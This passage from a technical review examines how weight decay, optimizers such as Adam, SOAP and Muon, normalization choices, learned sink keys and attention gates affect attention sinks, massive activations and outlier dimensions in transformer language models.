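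This pattern did not hold in the larger models, of about 1.4 billion parameters, that Peng and colleagues trained with an ordinary loss. Over three runs with learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0005, the sink rate rose and then fell as the learning rate increased, while average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.4% to 54.0%. Peng and colleagues conclude that a higher sink rate goes with better performance, but in these runs the model with the lowest sink rate scored highest. Each run stopped at 20 billion tokens, when sinks in models of this size are still forming, so the sink rates may mainly reflect how early sinks began to form in each run.

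### More weight decay, more sink heads

Sinks form even without weight decay. Gu and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 and kept the peak learning rate $\eta$ at 0.0004. The table also shows how many steps decay would take to shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about 37% of its size, calculated as $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The actual time is longer because the learning rate falls during training.

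| Weight decay | Steps to shrink to 37% | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 2,500,000 | 15.39% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 2,500 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 1,250 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 500 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Each run lasted 20,000 steps. The first three rows are nearly identical because decay that slow hardly changes the weights in that time. The sink rate more than doubles once the run is several times longer than decay takes to shrink the weights substantially, as it is at 0.5. At 2.0 and above, decay shrinks weights faster than the model can learn them. The model in the last row lacks sinks, but it has also learned little. Its loss of 5.24 corresponds to a perplexity of about 189, compared with 41 without decay.

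The extra sink heads at a weight decay of 0.5 did not improve the model, whose loss was slightly higher than with no decay. The sweep also does not show whether a model with 41% sink heads depends on the first token more than one with 15%.

Gu and colleagues don't explain why weight decay would increase the number of sink heads. One might expect the opposite, because decay pulls the weights that produce queries and keys toward zero, and smaller queries and keys give smaller differences in attention scores.

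### Continuing one run with and without decay

McClendon and colleagues measured how weight decay affects the size of activations. They trained a 51-million-parameter model (8 layers, width 512) for 40,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1. Its massive activation rose and then declined.

To test whether weight decay causes the decline, they took a checkpoint from near the peak and trained it further twice, once with weight decay on and once with it set to zero. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and started with the checkpoint's AdamW running averages. Each run lasted 8,000 steps at a constant learning rate.

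The median size of the activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it. In another continuation of training, the learning rate followed its normal downward schedule and the median fell by 18%, so a falling learning rate adds to the decline but isn't required for it.

The two copies differed only in their weight decay, so the comparison is strong evidence that weight decay caused the difference in the median. It is weaker evidence about the massive activation, which fluctuated more and levelled off instead of declining while the learning rate was constant.

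They then varied the weight decay, continuing from the checkpoint with values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 while the learning rate fell on schedule. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. With no decay, the activation did not peak within the period they observed.

### Why four times the decay halves the peak

A massive activation gets its size from the weights that write to its coordinate, which sit in particular rows of the output matrices of every layer. Let $w$ now stand for all of these writer weights together. Let $u$ be AdamW's step for them before multiplication by the learning rate, the fraction in the update rule above. Some of each step lengthens $w$ and decay shortens it. If we ignore terms in $\eta^2$, the length changes at each step by

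$$\Delta\|w\| \approx \eta\,\big(D - \lambda\|w\|\big), \qquad D = -\frac{\langle w, u\rangle}{\|w\|}$$

$D$ is how far the step moves $w$ in the direction it already points. Growth stops when $D$ equals the shrinkage from weight decay, $\lambda\|w\|$.

To turn this into a prediction about size, McClendon and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that the magnitude of the activation, $a$, is proportional to $\|w\|$. The other is that the push depends on the magnitude as a power, $D = c\,a^{q}$, with $c$ and $q$ constant. Substituting both into the balance gives

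$$c\,a^{q} \propto \lambda a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

In the four runs, the peak fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, which requires $q = -1$. The push then equals $c/a$, so it weakens as the activation grows.

Suppose $c$ is 16,000 and the decay is 0.1, in units where $a$ equals $\|w\|$. The activation stops growing at 400, where the push, $16{,}000/400$, and the pull, $0.1 \times 400$, are both 40. With a decay of 0.4, it stops at 200, where the push, $16{,}000/200$, and the pull, $0.4 \times 200$, are both 80. Quadrupling the decay therefore halves the peak, whereas it would cut the peak to a quarter if the push were the same at every size.

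The exponent of $-1/2$ is a fit to the sweep, and the balance model did not predict it in advance. McClendon and colleagues measured exponents from $-0.51$ to $-0.57$, depending on how they estimated the peak, which puts $q$ between about $-0.96$ and $-0.75$.

The model also predicts how the length grows before the peak. While decay is still negligible, the length $a$ grows by $\eta c/a$ per step, so $a^2$ grows at a constant rate and $a$ grows as the square root of training time. The writer weights did grow this way.

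The timing of the peak is less certain. McClendon and colleagues report that the peak comes earlier in proportion to the logarithm of the weight decay, with a correlation of $-0.985$, but four values of weight decay are too few to establish the shape of the curve. If doubling the weight decay halved the time to the peak, the same four values would still give a correlation of $-0.96$.

### Another explanation for the same exponent

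The model ignores the $\eta^2$ term, but that term can also make weights grow. A step at right angles to $w$ makes it slightly longer, just as walking due east from a point north of a town takes you further from the town. Suppose AdamW's steps had no consistent outward push at all and were unrelated to one another. The squared length would then change per step by about

$$\eta^2\|u\|^2 - 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad\text{which is zero when}\qquad \|w\| = \|u\|\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

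This length is also proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and the weights would also grow as the square root of time before decay mattered. Neither result can therefore show whether the activation grows because the loss keeps pushing it outward or because sideways steps accumulate. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) on a related equilibrium between updates and decay, but they don't use the sweep to separate the two explanations.

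Varying the learning rate could distinguish the two versions. Cutting it to a quarter would halve the final length in the sideways version, but would not change it in the outward-push version unless $c$ depends on the learning rate. He and colleagues found smaller outliers at lower learning rates, which somewhat favours the sideways version, but training may have ended before those models reached any balance.

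Direct measurements in Pythia 410M suggest instead that training pushes large coordinates outward. McClendon and colleagues estimated the outward push on groups of coordinates at three checkpoints, using 200 batches of Wikipedia text. Relative to the length of the writer weights, the push was above Pythia's weight decay of 0.01 for the large coordinates and close to zero for randomly chosen ones. A purely sideways process would give a push near zero for both groups.

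### What the balance leaves out

With constant $c$, $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the activation levels off and stays level in both versions of the balance. This fits the plateau at a constant learning rate but doesn't explain the later decline in the original run.

With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the massive activation declined even though its writer weights grew. Their length rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which lowered the activation by about a fifth. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why the weights produced less per unit. The writer weights shrank only with strong decay.

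This also weakens the account of the peak. If the writer weights were still growing after the activation peaked, push and pull cannot have been exactly equal at the peak. They may have been nearly equal, since the weights grew only 6% over the activation's whole decline. But the assumption that magnitude is proportional to weight length must have been failing by then.

The sweep covers four weight decay values in one 51-million-parameter model trained on about 2 billion tokens. That model has many large coordinates of similar size, whereas in Pythia models trained for 150 times as long, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. The sweep does not show whether the square-root rule holds for a model with billions of parameters.

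### How stronger decay can mean more sinks and smaller activations

More weight decay increased the sink rate in one set of experiments and lowered the peak of the massive activation in the other. These results are compatible because the sink rate measures how many heads attend mostly to the first token, while the peak measures the size of one value in that token's vector. The experiments tested overlapping ranges of weight decay, so the difference isn't simply that one set used much stronger decay.

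Normalization allows activations to shrink without weakening the sink much. Suppose quadrupling the weight decay halved the carrier activation of the hypothetical token described earlier, from 300 to 150. Its normalized value would fall only from 31.4 to 30.9, and the key that attracts attention would barely change. The V-scale models also formed strong sinks with much smaller activations.

This explains why smaller activations need not reduce the number of sink heads. The reason weight decay adds sink heads is still unknown. A useful experiment would measure the sink rate and the carrier's magnitude in the same weight decay sweep, ideally with an ablation at each decay value to test whether the model's dependence changes too.

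### Why Adam favours single coordinates

A network could store the information in one large residual-stream coordinate along a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates, none of them unusually large. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weight matrices that read and write it to match, the network computes the same function, apart from the effect of the learned per-coordinate scales in normalization. An explanation of outlier dimensions therefore has to cover why they align with single coordinates as well as why they are large.

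According to McClendon and colleagues, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment, and attributed it to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate.

An example with two weights shows how such scaling can matter. The gradient on the first weight is always $-0.001$, while the gradient on the second alternates between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so it averages zero.

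Plain gradient descent moves the first weight, whose gradient is small but steady, by only $0.001\eta$ per step. Adam divides the weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Both are 0.001, so Adam moves the weight by $\eta$ per step, a thousand times as far. The second weight hardly moves under Adam because its average gradient is near zero.

Suppose we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate mixes the steady gradient with the alternating one. The average gradient in each coordinate has magnitude 0.0007, but the typical magnitude is 0.07 because the alternating part dominates. Adam moves each coordinate by only about $0.01\eta$, which adds up to $0.014\eta$ along the original steady direction. This is about 70 times less than before the rotation, purely because the steady gradient now shares its coordinates with the alternating one. Plain gradient descent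 moves by $0.001\eta$ in that direction both before and after the rotation.

A massive activation barely varies with the input, so the gradient that maintains it could plausibly be small and steady. Measurements in Pythia 410M fit this. Before Adam's scaling, the outward push on the large coordinates was around 0.0001 relative to the length of the weights that write to them, a hundredth of the weight decay. After scaling, the push exceeded the weight decay.

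The absolute size of the push before Adam's scaling means little, because multiplying the loss by 1,000 would multiply that push by 1,000 and leave AdamW's steps almost unchanged. The contrast with random coordinates after scaling is better evidence that Adam sustains the large coordinates. That contrast is still approximate, because McClendon and colleagues reconstructed Adam's averages from the finished checkpoints and a different text.

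### Rotating the optimizer

If Adam's axes cause the alignment, running Adam along different axes should weaken it. He and colleagues tested this with SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradients of each weight matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. SOAP computes the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training. They also tested AdaFactor, which also scales each weight separately, with and without a similar rotation. In 130-million-parameter models, the rotated version of each optimizer produced much smaller outliers. According to He and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result with random rotations.

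The optimizer's effect is clearest in a 125-million-parameter model based on Meta's OPT design and trained on about 12 billion tokens. At the same learning rate, the average kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. Storing weights and activations as 8-bit numbers raised the AdamW model's perplexity from 15.4 to 59, but the SOAP model's only from 14.8 to 16.4. The SOAP model also had the lower perplexity before this conversion, so its smaller outliers were not a sign of poorer training.

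A milder test left the axes unchanged and made Adam less adaptive by increasing $\epsilon$. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 0.000001. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the weight moves by $0.99\eta$ per step. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, it moves by only $0.09\eta$, while a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 still moves by $0.99\eta$. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore takes away the advantage Adam gives specifically to tiny, steady gradients.

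Raising $\epsilon$ in the 125-million-parameter model lowered the kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6, and the perplexity after 8-bit compression rose from 59 to 216. Lower kurtosis therefore doesn't guarantee easier compression, although large differences in kurtosis do match differences in ease of compression. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, kurtosis averaged over the layers exceeded 600 with the usual $\epsilon$ and peaked below 10 with the larger one. The larger $\epsilon$ also slowed training considerably.

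These results fit Guo and colleagues' toy networks, which developed no large hidden states under plain stochastic gradient descent, an optimizer without per-coordinate scaling.

### A trillion tokens without the usual outliers

According to McClendon and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) found that outlier dimensions depend on the conditions of pretraining and are not an inherent product of model size. This was an early challenge to researchers' previous belief that size causes outliers to appear throughout a model once it passes roughly 7 billion parameters.

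Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, set out to train a model without outliers at a realistic scale. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix of gradients can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1:

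$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\mapsto\; UV^{\top}$$

In practice it applies this to a running average of gradients. It can strengthen a weak but steady signal, as Adam can, but unlike Adam it has no preferred axes. If we rotate the gradient by a matrix $R$, the gradient becomes $RU\Sigma V^{\top}$ and the step becomes $RUV^{\top}$, which is the original step rotated by $R$.

Muon alone was not enough to prevent outliers. Park and colleagues compared models of 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens of training, using excess kurtosis, a related measure that is zero for a bell curve. The last column gives the average score when weights, activations, and stored keys and values all use 4 bits.

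| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Average score on 10 tests | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

The other two changes remove places where individual coordinates are still treated separately. Park and colleagues replaced the separate learned scales in normalization with one scale shared by all coordinates. They kept Adam for the word embeddings, because using Muon there slowed training by a further 6%. To stop outliers in the embeddings from spreading, they added two learned matrices that can mix the coordinates, one after the embedding layer and one before the output layer.

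Two models that each combined Muon with only one of these changes had excess kurtosis of 67 and 703. A model that also used Muon for the embeddings still had 361. Excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training only with the full combination.

The small effect of Muon alone seems to conflict with the large effect of SOAP. The reason isn't clear, because the two experiments differ in optimizer, model size, amount of training and measure of kurtosis. The results do show that Adam's scaling of the weight matrices is not the only cause of outliers, since replacing it with Muon reduced kurtosis by just 13%.

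Park and colleagues then trained the full combination on 1 trillion tokens, and the outliers still did not appear. For comparison, they trained an Adam model of the same size on the same number of tokens. At 4-bit precision, the Muon model averaged 35.7 on the ten tests and the Adam model averaged 26.5, which is close to the score from guessing on several of the tests. Training with Muon took about 2% longer.

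After 4-bit rounding, the Adam model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14,476, compared with 46 for the Muon model. Park and colleagues also tested QuaRot, which rotates a finished model's internal vectors before rounding. Rotation spreads a large value over many coordinates without changing what the unrounded model computes. With QuaRot, the Adam model's perplexity fell to 16.6 and the Muon model's to 14.4. This supports the view that most of the Adam model's disadvantage came from having its large values in so few coordinates.

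### Sinks without massive activations

The model trained without outliers still had attention sinks. Park and colleagues found no activation more than six standard deviations from the mean, yet many heads attended heavily to the first tokens. They don't give a sink rate that can be compared directly with the Adam model's.

Park and colleagues compared how the two models produce the sink pattern. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few coordinates of the queries and keys were very large, and most tokens other than the sink got strongly negative attention scores. In the other model, many coordinates contributed and the scores were more balanced. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a sink at 8 with every other token at 0 has the same effect as a sink at 0 with every other token at $-8$. They suggest that models develop the strongly negative scores when training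 already favours concentrating large values in a few coordinates.

This was a qualitative look at one model of each kind, but it agrees with the V-scale experiments.

*On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked language models with a publicly known optimizer all trained with AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that Muon and its variants are significantly overrepresented. One example is Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Developers typically pair Muon with Adam for the embeddings, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes. Park and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of 1,575 with a similar setup, so a model trained with Muon may still have outliers.

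Developers can also leave the optimizer alone and penalize large activations directly. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that lowers the most extreme activations from over 10,000 to below 20. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout pretraining, standard training collapsed, but models trained with this penalty matched the performance of 16-bit training and processed text 36% faster. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, clipping outliers during training made models worse. Clipping reduces an activation only after the weights have produced it, whereas a penalty changes the gradients so that training favors weights that don't produce large activations.

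## Which choices of normalization and attention design prevent them, and are they needed at all?

Massive activations and attention sinks respond to changes in different parts of the architecture. Changing how a transformer normalizes its vectors can shrink massive activations more than tenfold while leaving most sinks in place. Sinks largely disappear when an attention head has another way to output almost nothing, such as a gate or an extra key. It is harder to say whether a network needs sinks, because most changes that remove them also give the network a substitute.

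### Moving the normalization step

A post-norm model, such as BERT, normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition. When Gu and colleagues retrained their small LLaMA-style model with post-norm, the sink rate fell only from 18.18% to 13.54%. Massive activations still appeared just before the normalization step, but not in the stream passed to the next layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated the two structures more clearly by training Llama-style models that differed only in their normalization. Each model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

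| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich: also normalizes each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization limits how much a block can add. It divides the block's output by its RMS, so no coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional output can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ in magnitude unless a learned scale then enlarges it. This makes it harder for a single feed-forward block to add a value in the thousands.

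Normalizing only the queries and keys nearly eliminated massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that these activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that the value vectors in this design come from an unnormalized input. A massive activation could pass into them at full size, and a sink is harmless only if its value vector is small.

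DynamicTanh replaces each coordinate $x$ with $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. It treats each coordinate separately, so massive activations can no longer shrink the other coordinates. The model using it still had more sink heads than any other model in the table.

Replacing normalization hurt training much more in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, which tested DynamicTanh in 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. Training worked only at the lowest learning rate tried, 0.0005. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216.

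The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. The ordinary model in that comparison trained at 0.0043, almost nine times the rate of the DynamicTanh model, so the gap in loss reflects both the learning rate and DynamicTanh itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained at 0.0003, where DynamicTanh was stable. DynamicTanh may do little harm when the learning rate is low, but a lot when it rules out a higher one.

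### Large activations with few sinks

Like V-scale and the outlier-free Muon model, the normalization experiments show that strong sinks do not require massive activations. Massive activations can also occur without strong sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a standard pre-norm model on the usual texts but computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096. The sink rate fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1.

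Turning off weight decay also moved the largest activation and the sink rate in opposite directions, with the activation rising from 3,818 to 12,275 and the sink rate falling from 46.0% to 33.8%. Separate experiments on much smaller models had found the same changes, but here both were measured in the same pair of runs.

Other parts of the architecture affect how strong the structures become. The usual feed-forward block in Llama models, SwiGLU, multiplies two projections of the same input. For the carriers in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the two projections nearly coincide, so the block's output at coordinate $k$ is roughly

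$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ is a direction that all the carriers share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Doubling the alignment with $s$ quadruples the output, which helps explain how one block can create a massive activation in a single step. But SwiGLU isn't necessary. Models with a single linear layer in its place, or with attention layers only, still developed activations above 600 and sink rates of 59% and 74%.

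The size of each attention head matters more for sinks, but smaller heads also raise perplexity. With 32 heads per layer, cutting the head dimension from 128 to 8 lowered the sink rate from 46.0% to 4.1% and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Many small heads with the same total dimension gave a sink rate of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others.

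Position encoding makes little difference to whether sinks form. Gu and colleagues tried five encodings and a model without any, and every model had a sink rate between 18% and 36%.

### A key that belongs to no token

An ordinary head can switch off only by attending to some token with a harmless value vector. Gu and colleagues added another option: a learned key $k^*$ for each head, with a value vector fixed at zero. The output at token $t$ becomes

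$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{tj}}\,v_j}{e^{s_{t*}} + \sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{tj}}}$$

where $s_{tj}$ is the score for token $j$ and $s_{t*}$ is the score for the learned key. That key adds to the denominator and contributes nothing to the numerator. In the earlier 64-token example, if all the real tokens score 0 and the learned key scores 8, the output shrinks to 64/3,045, or about 2%, of the average value vector. No real token has to give up its value vector.

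The learned key became the sink for 73.34% of heads, and the first token's sink rate fell from 18.18% to zero. Massive activations also disappeared, while the loss barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. Adding a learned bias only to the output barely lowered the first token's sink rate, to 17.53%.

Gu and colleagues then gave the learned key a fixed, nonzero value vector, so attending to that key added an unwanted vector to the head's output.

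| Length of the fixed value vector | Sink rate, learned key | Sink rate, first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 3.71 |

As the learned key became less effective at turning a head off, the sink and the massive activations returned to the first token. This is some of the clearest evidence that sinks form where a head can place attention without affecting its output.

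Models trained with learned sink parameters come to depend on those parameters instead of on the first token. When Gu and colleagues removed the parameters from finished models, the first token did not become a sink, and performance dropped significantly.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a similar learned sink. According to *A Unified View*, their real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations, although outlier dimensions remain.

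A closely related change adds the constant 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a key whose score is always 0 and whose value is zero. According to Vemula, *From Attention to Activation* found that this removes the sink but leaves the massive activations. The contrast with Gu and colleagues' learned keys suggests that massive activations do not always exist to support sinks.

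### Dropping the sum-to-one rule

A head could also switch off if its weights did not have to add up to one. Sigmoid attention passes each score separately through $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which lies between 0 and 1. If every score is $-8$, each weight is about 0.0003, and 64 of them add up to only about 0.02.

Gu and colleagues tested small models with and without a normalization step that makes the attention weights sum to one. Sigmoid attention without normalization had a sink rate of 0.44% and a loss of 3.70. Adding the normalization raised the sink rate to 30.24%, with a loss of 3.74. In these models, attention sinks depend on the weights summing to one, not on the exponential function in softmax.

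In a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing softmax with unnormalized sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and removed the massive activations. It also raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10, which is about 3% higher perplexity. Sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so Gu and colleagues divided each weight by the sum before computing the sink rate. The low rate therefore reflects how attention is distributed, not just the small size of the weights.

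### Gates that switch heads off

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and placed a gate after it:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(x W_g)$$

Here $y$ is a head's output, $x$ is the current token's normalized hidden state, and $W_g$ holds the gate's learned weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each coordinate of $y$ by its own gate value between 0 and 1. When the gate values are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

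The gates reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Using the same 201 million extra parameters for more query heads lowered it only to 5.953. A simpler version of the gates, with one multiplier per head and only 1.6 million extra parameters, lowered it to 5.792.

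Qiu and colleagues attribute part of these gains to a separate effect of the gate, so the gains don't show that sinks were limiting the ordinary model. Without a gate, the matrix that produces value vectors and the matrix that follows the head amount to a single linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute something more complicated.

Gates also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model reached a perplexity of 9.195 without gates and 7.325 with them. Sandwich normalization lowered the ungated model's perplexity almost as much, to 7.407. Since sandwich normalization barely changed the sink rate in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models, stability at a high learning rate probably doesn't require removing sinks.

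Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied which kinds of gate can replace a sink. The table gives the sink rates for their gated 7-billion-parameter models. Without a gate, the rate was 46.0%. Perplexity was between 10.0 and 10.2 in every case.

| What sets the gate | One gate per coordinate | One gate per head | One gate for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
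| Learned constant | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

A gate set only by the token's position left the sink rate at 41.1%, and one set by its original word embedding left it at 31.1%. To replace most sinks, a gate has to respond to the current context and control heads separately. A constant gate could weaken a head on every text, but it could not turn the head off for some texts and leave it on for others. These results fit the view that sinks let the model turn heads off when they aren't needed better than the view that any extra multiplier disrupts sinks.

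### Outlier dimensions as a volume control

Gating attention does not remove outlier dimensions. *A Unified View*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, examined Qwen3-Next, an open model with gated attention. The model had no prominent massive activations (its largest activation was 38.5), but coordinate 1572 was still consistently larger than the others.

According to the follow-up, these coordinates raise the token's RMS, so normalization shrinks its other coordinates. The network can suppress the large coordinate itself by learning a tiny scale for it, about 0.006 in some models, compared with an average of 1.

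Suppose a vector has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its RMS is about 3.3, so normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.30 and the large one to 30. A learned scale of 0.006 on the large coordinate then reduces it to 0.18. The next layer receives the ordinary coordinates at a smaller size, with the outlier almost entirely removed.

If this is what outliers do, a model with another volume control should need them less. Starting from a gated-attention model with a largest activation of 2,800, the researchers tried two additions:

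- **A learned multiplier for each coordinate before normalization** reduced the largest activation to 640. The multiplier can enlarge a modest coordinate just before the RMS calculation, so the stream no longer has to carry a huge one.
- **A gate after normalization** reduced it to 430, by controlling the volume directly.

The loss fell from 1.957 to 1.954 and 1.951, respectively. These differences are too small to show much about quality, but they indicate that the outliers shrank without visible harm to the model.

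Clipping is a stronger test because it removes large values without replacing them. In the ordinary model, clipping the residual stream at 100 made training diverge. With gates added to attention, clipping it at 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. Most of the harm from clipping therefore seems to come from disrupting the mechanism that lets attention turn off, and much less from clipping the outlier dimensions that remain after gating.

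### Does cheap removal make a sink an artifact?

According to Vemula, researchers who treat these structures as artifacts point out that small design changes remove them without hurting language modelling. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly conclude that the pre-norm design explains why sinks and massive activations occur together, and that a model can lose either one without performing worse.

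Networks probably don't need the huge values of massive activations themselves, since they can do without them under several unrelated design changes that shrink these values but leave attention sinks in place.

The case that networks can do without them is weaker for attention sinks than for outlier dimensions. Learned keys, unnormalized sigmoid attention and gates all let a head output almost nothing without attending to the first token. Their success shows that the first token can be replaced in this role, but not that heads could do without any way to output almost nothing. The sink returned when the learned key had a large value vector, which suggests that heads do need one.

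The models trained only on later positions are the best counterexample. When the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 5,120, the sink rate was 8.0% and perplexity was unchanged, even though the model used ordinary softmax and had no gate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby words by ignoring distant ones. The need for sinks may therefore depend on what the model has to predict. However, Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained on longer texts, and neither experiment explains the other's result.

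Sinks also form in different ways in different networks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to three interacting parts. The first feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into a massive activation, the key weights pick out its large coordinates, and a learned bias in the queries matches the resulting key.

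Later tokens gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. This fell to 25% without the query bias and to 4% when the researchers swapped the processed position signals of the first two tokens. Other architectures lack one or more of these components and still have sinks. We would expect this pattern if a sink's function mattered more than its implementation, though a strong tendency of training to produce sinks could also explain it. Interrupting one circuit can therefore disrupt the sink in a trained model without showing whether a model trained without that circuit would form a sink another way.

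### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

Ran-Milo's theorem gives the other side its most precise argument. The task, introduced earlier, requires an average of the previous tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. The formal version makes these assumptions:

- Three coordinates of each token's vector mark whether it is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token.
- The remaining coordinates hold content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The BOS token has no content.
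- Each sequence has one trigger, at a random position after BOS.
- The model's error is its largest error at any position in any possible sequence.

Let $\alpha_{i,1}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to BOS. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every single-layer softmax attention model with error at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

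$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

As outlined earlier, if a head kept a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, many possible tokens would need almost-zero value vectors. At least two of these tokens, $z$ and $z'$, differ substantially in a single content coordinate.

The proof then places $z$ and $z'$ in separate sequences, each between BOS and a trigger. The correct output is the average of the trigger and $z$ in one sequence and of the trigger and $z'$ in the other, so the two outputs differ by $(z-z')/2$. But the model has nearly erased both tokens. The trigger's value vector cannot supply this difference, because it can change the output only along one line, and the proof chooses a content coordinate that this line doesn't cover. The model must therefore make a large error on at least one sequence, which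 contradicts the assumption.

The same reasoning applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never increases the weight on an existing one. Learned zero-value keys remove this minimum because they can take almost all the weight away from real tokens. The sink-free solution mentioned earlier uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. Trained softmax and ReLU models behaved as the theorems predict. In softmax models with several layers, some heads had sinks and others in the same model did not, which is consistent with the weaker guarantee for deeper models.

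The theorem is convincing for the task but is weaker evidence about language models. It gives no numerical value for $\eta$, and a language model minimizes its average loss, not its worst error. The theorem also leaves out feed-forward blocks. In principle, such a block could read the trigger marker and erase the head's output everywhere else, so a complete transformer might solve the task without a sink.

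### Forcing the sink to form early

If sinks are useful, a model that gets one sooner might learn faster. Peng and colleagues tested this by reserving 16 coordinates of the residual stream for the first position. At every layer, they set the first position's other coordinates to zero, and set the reserved 16 to zero at every other position. Each layer can then recognize the first token immediately, and the token doesn't need a massive activation to suppress its other coordinates.

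They trained models of roughly 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates, and again on 100 billion tokens. They also trained gated models, and gave the ordinary models extra feed-forward parameters to match those added by the gates. The accuracy columns below show averages over the three learning rates for the shorter runs and over the last three checkpoints for the longer ones. Each score covers five tests.

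| Model | Sink rate, 20B tokens | Accuracy, 20B | Sink rate, 100B tokens | Accuracy, 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33–68% | 53.2% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Forced sink, 16 coordinates | 71–77% | 55.3% | 93% | 61.3% |
| Forced sink, 32 coordinates | – | – | 92% | 61.7% |
| Gated attention | below 1% | 55.3% | 2% | 61.6% |

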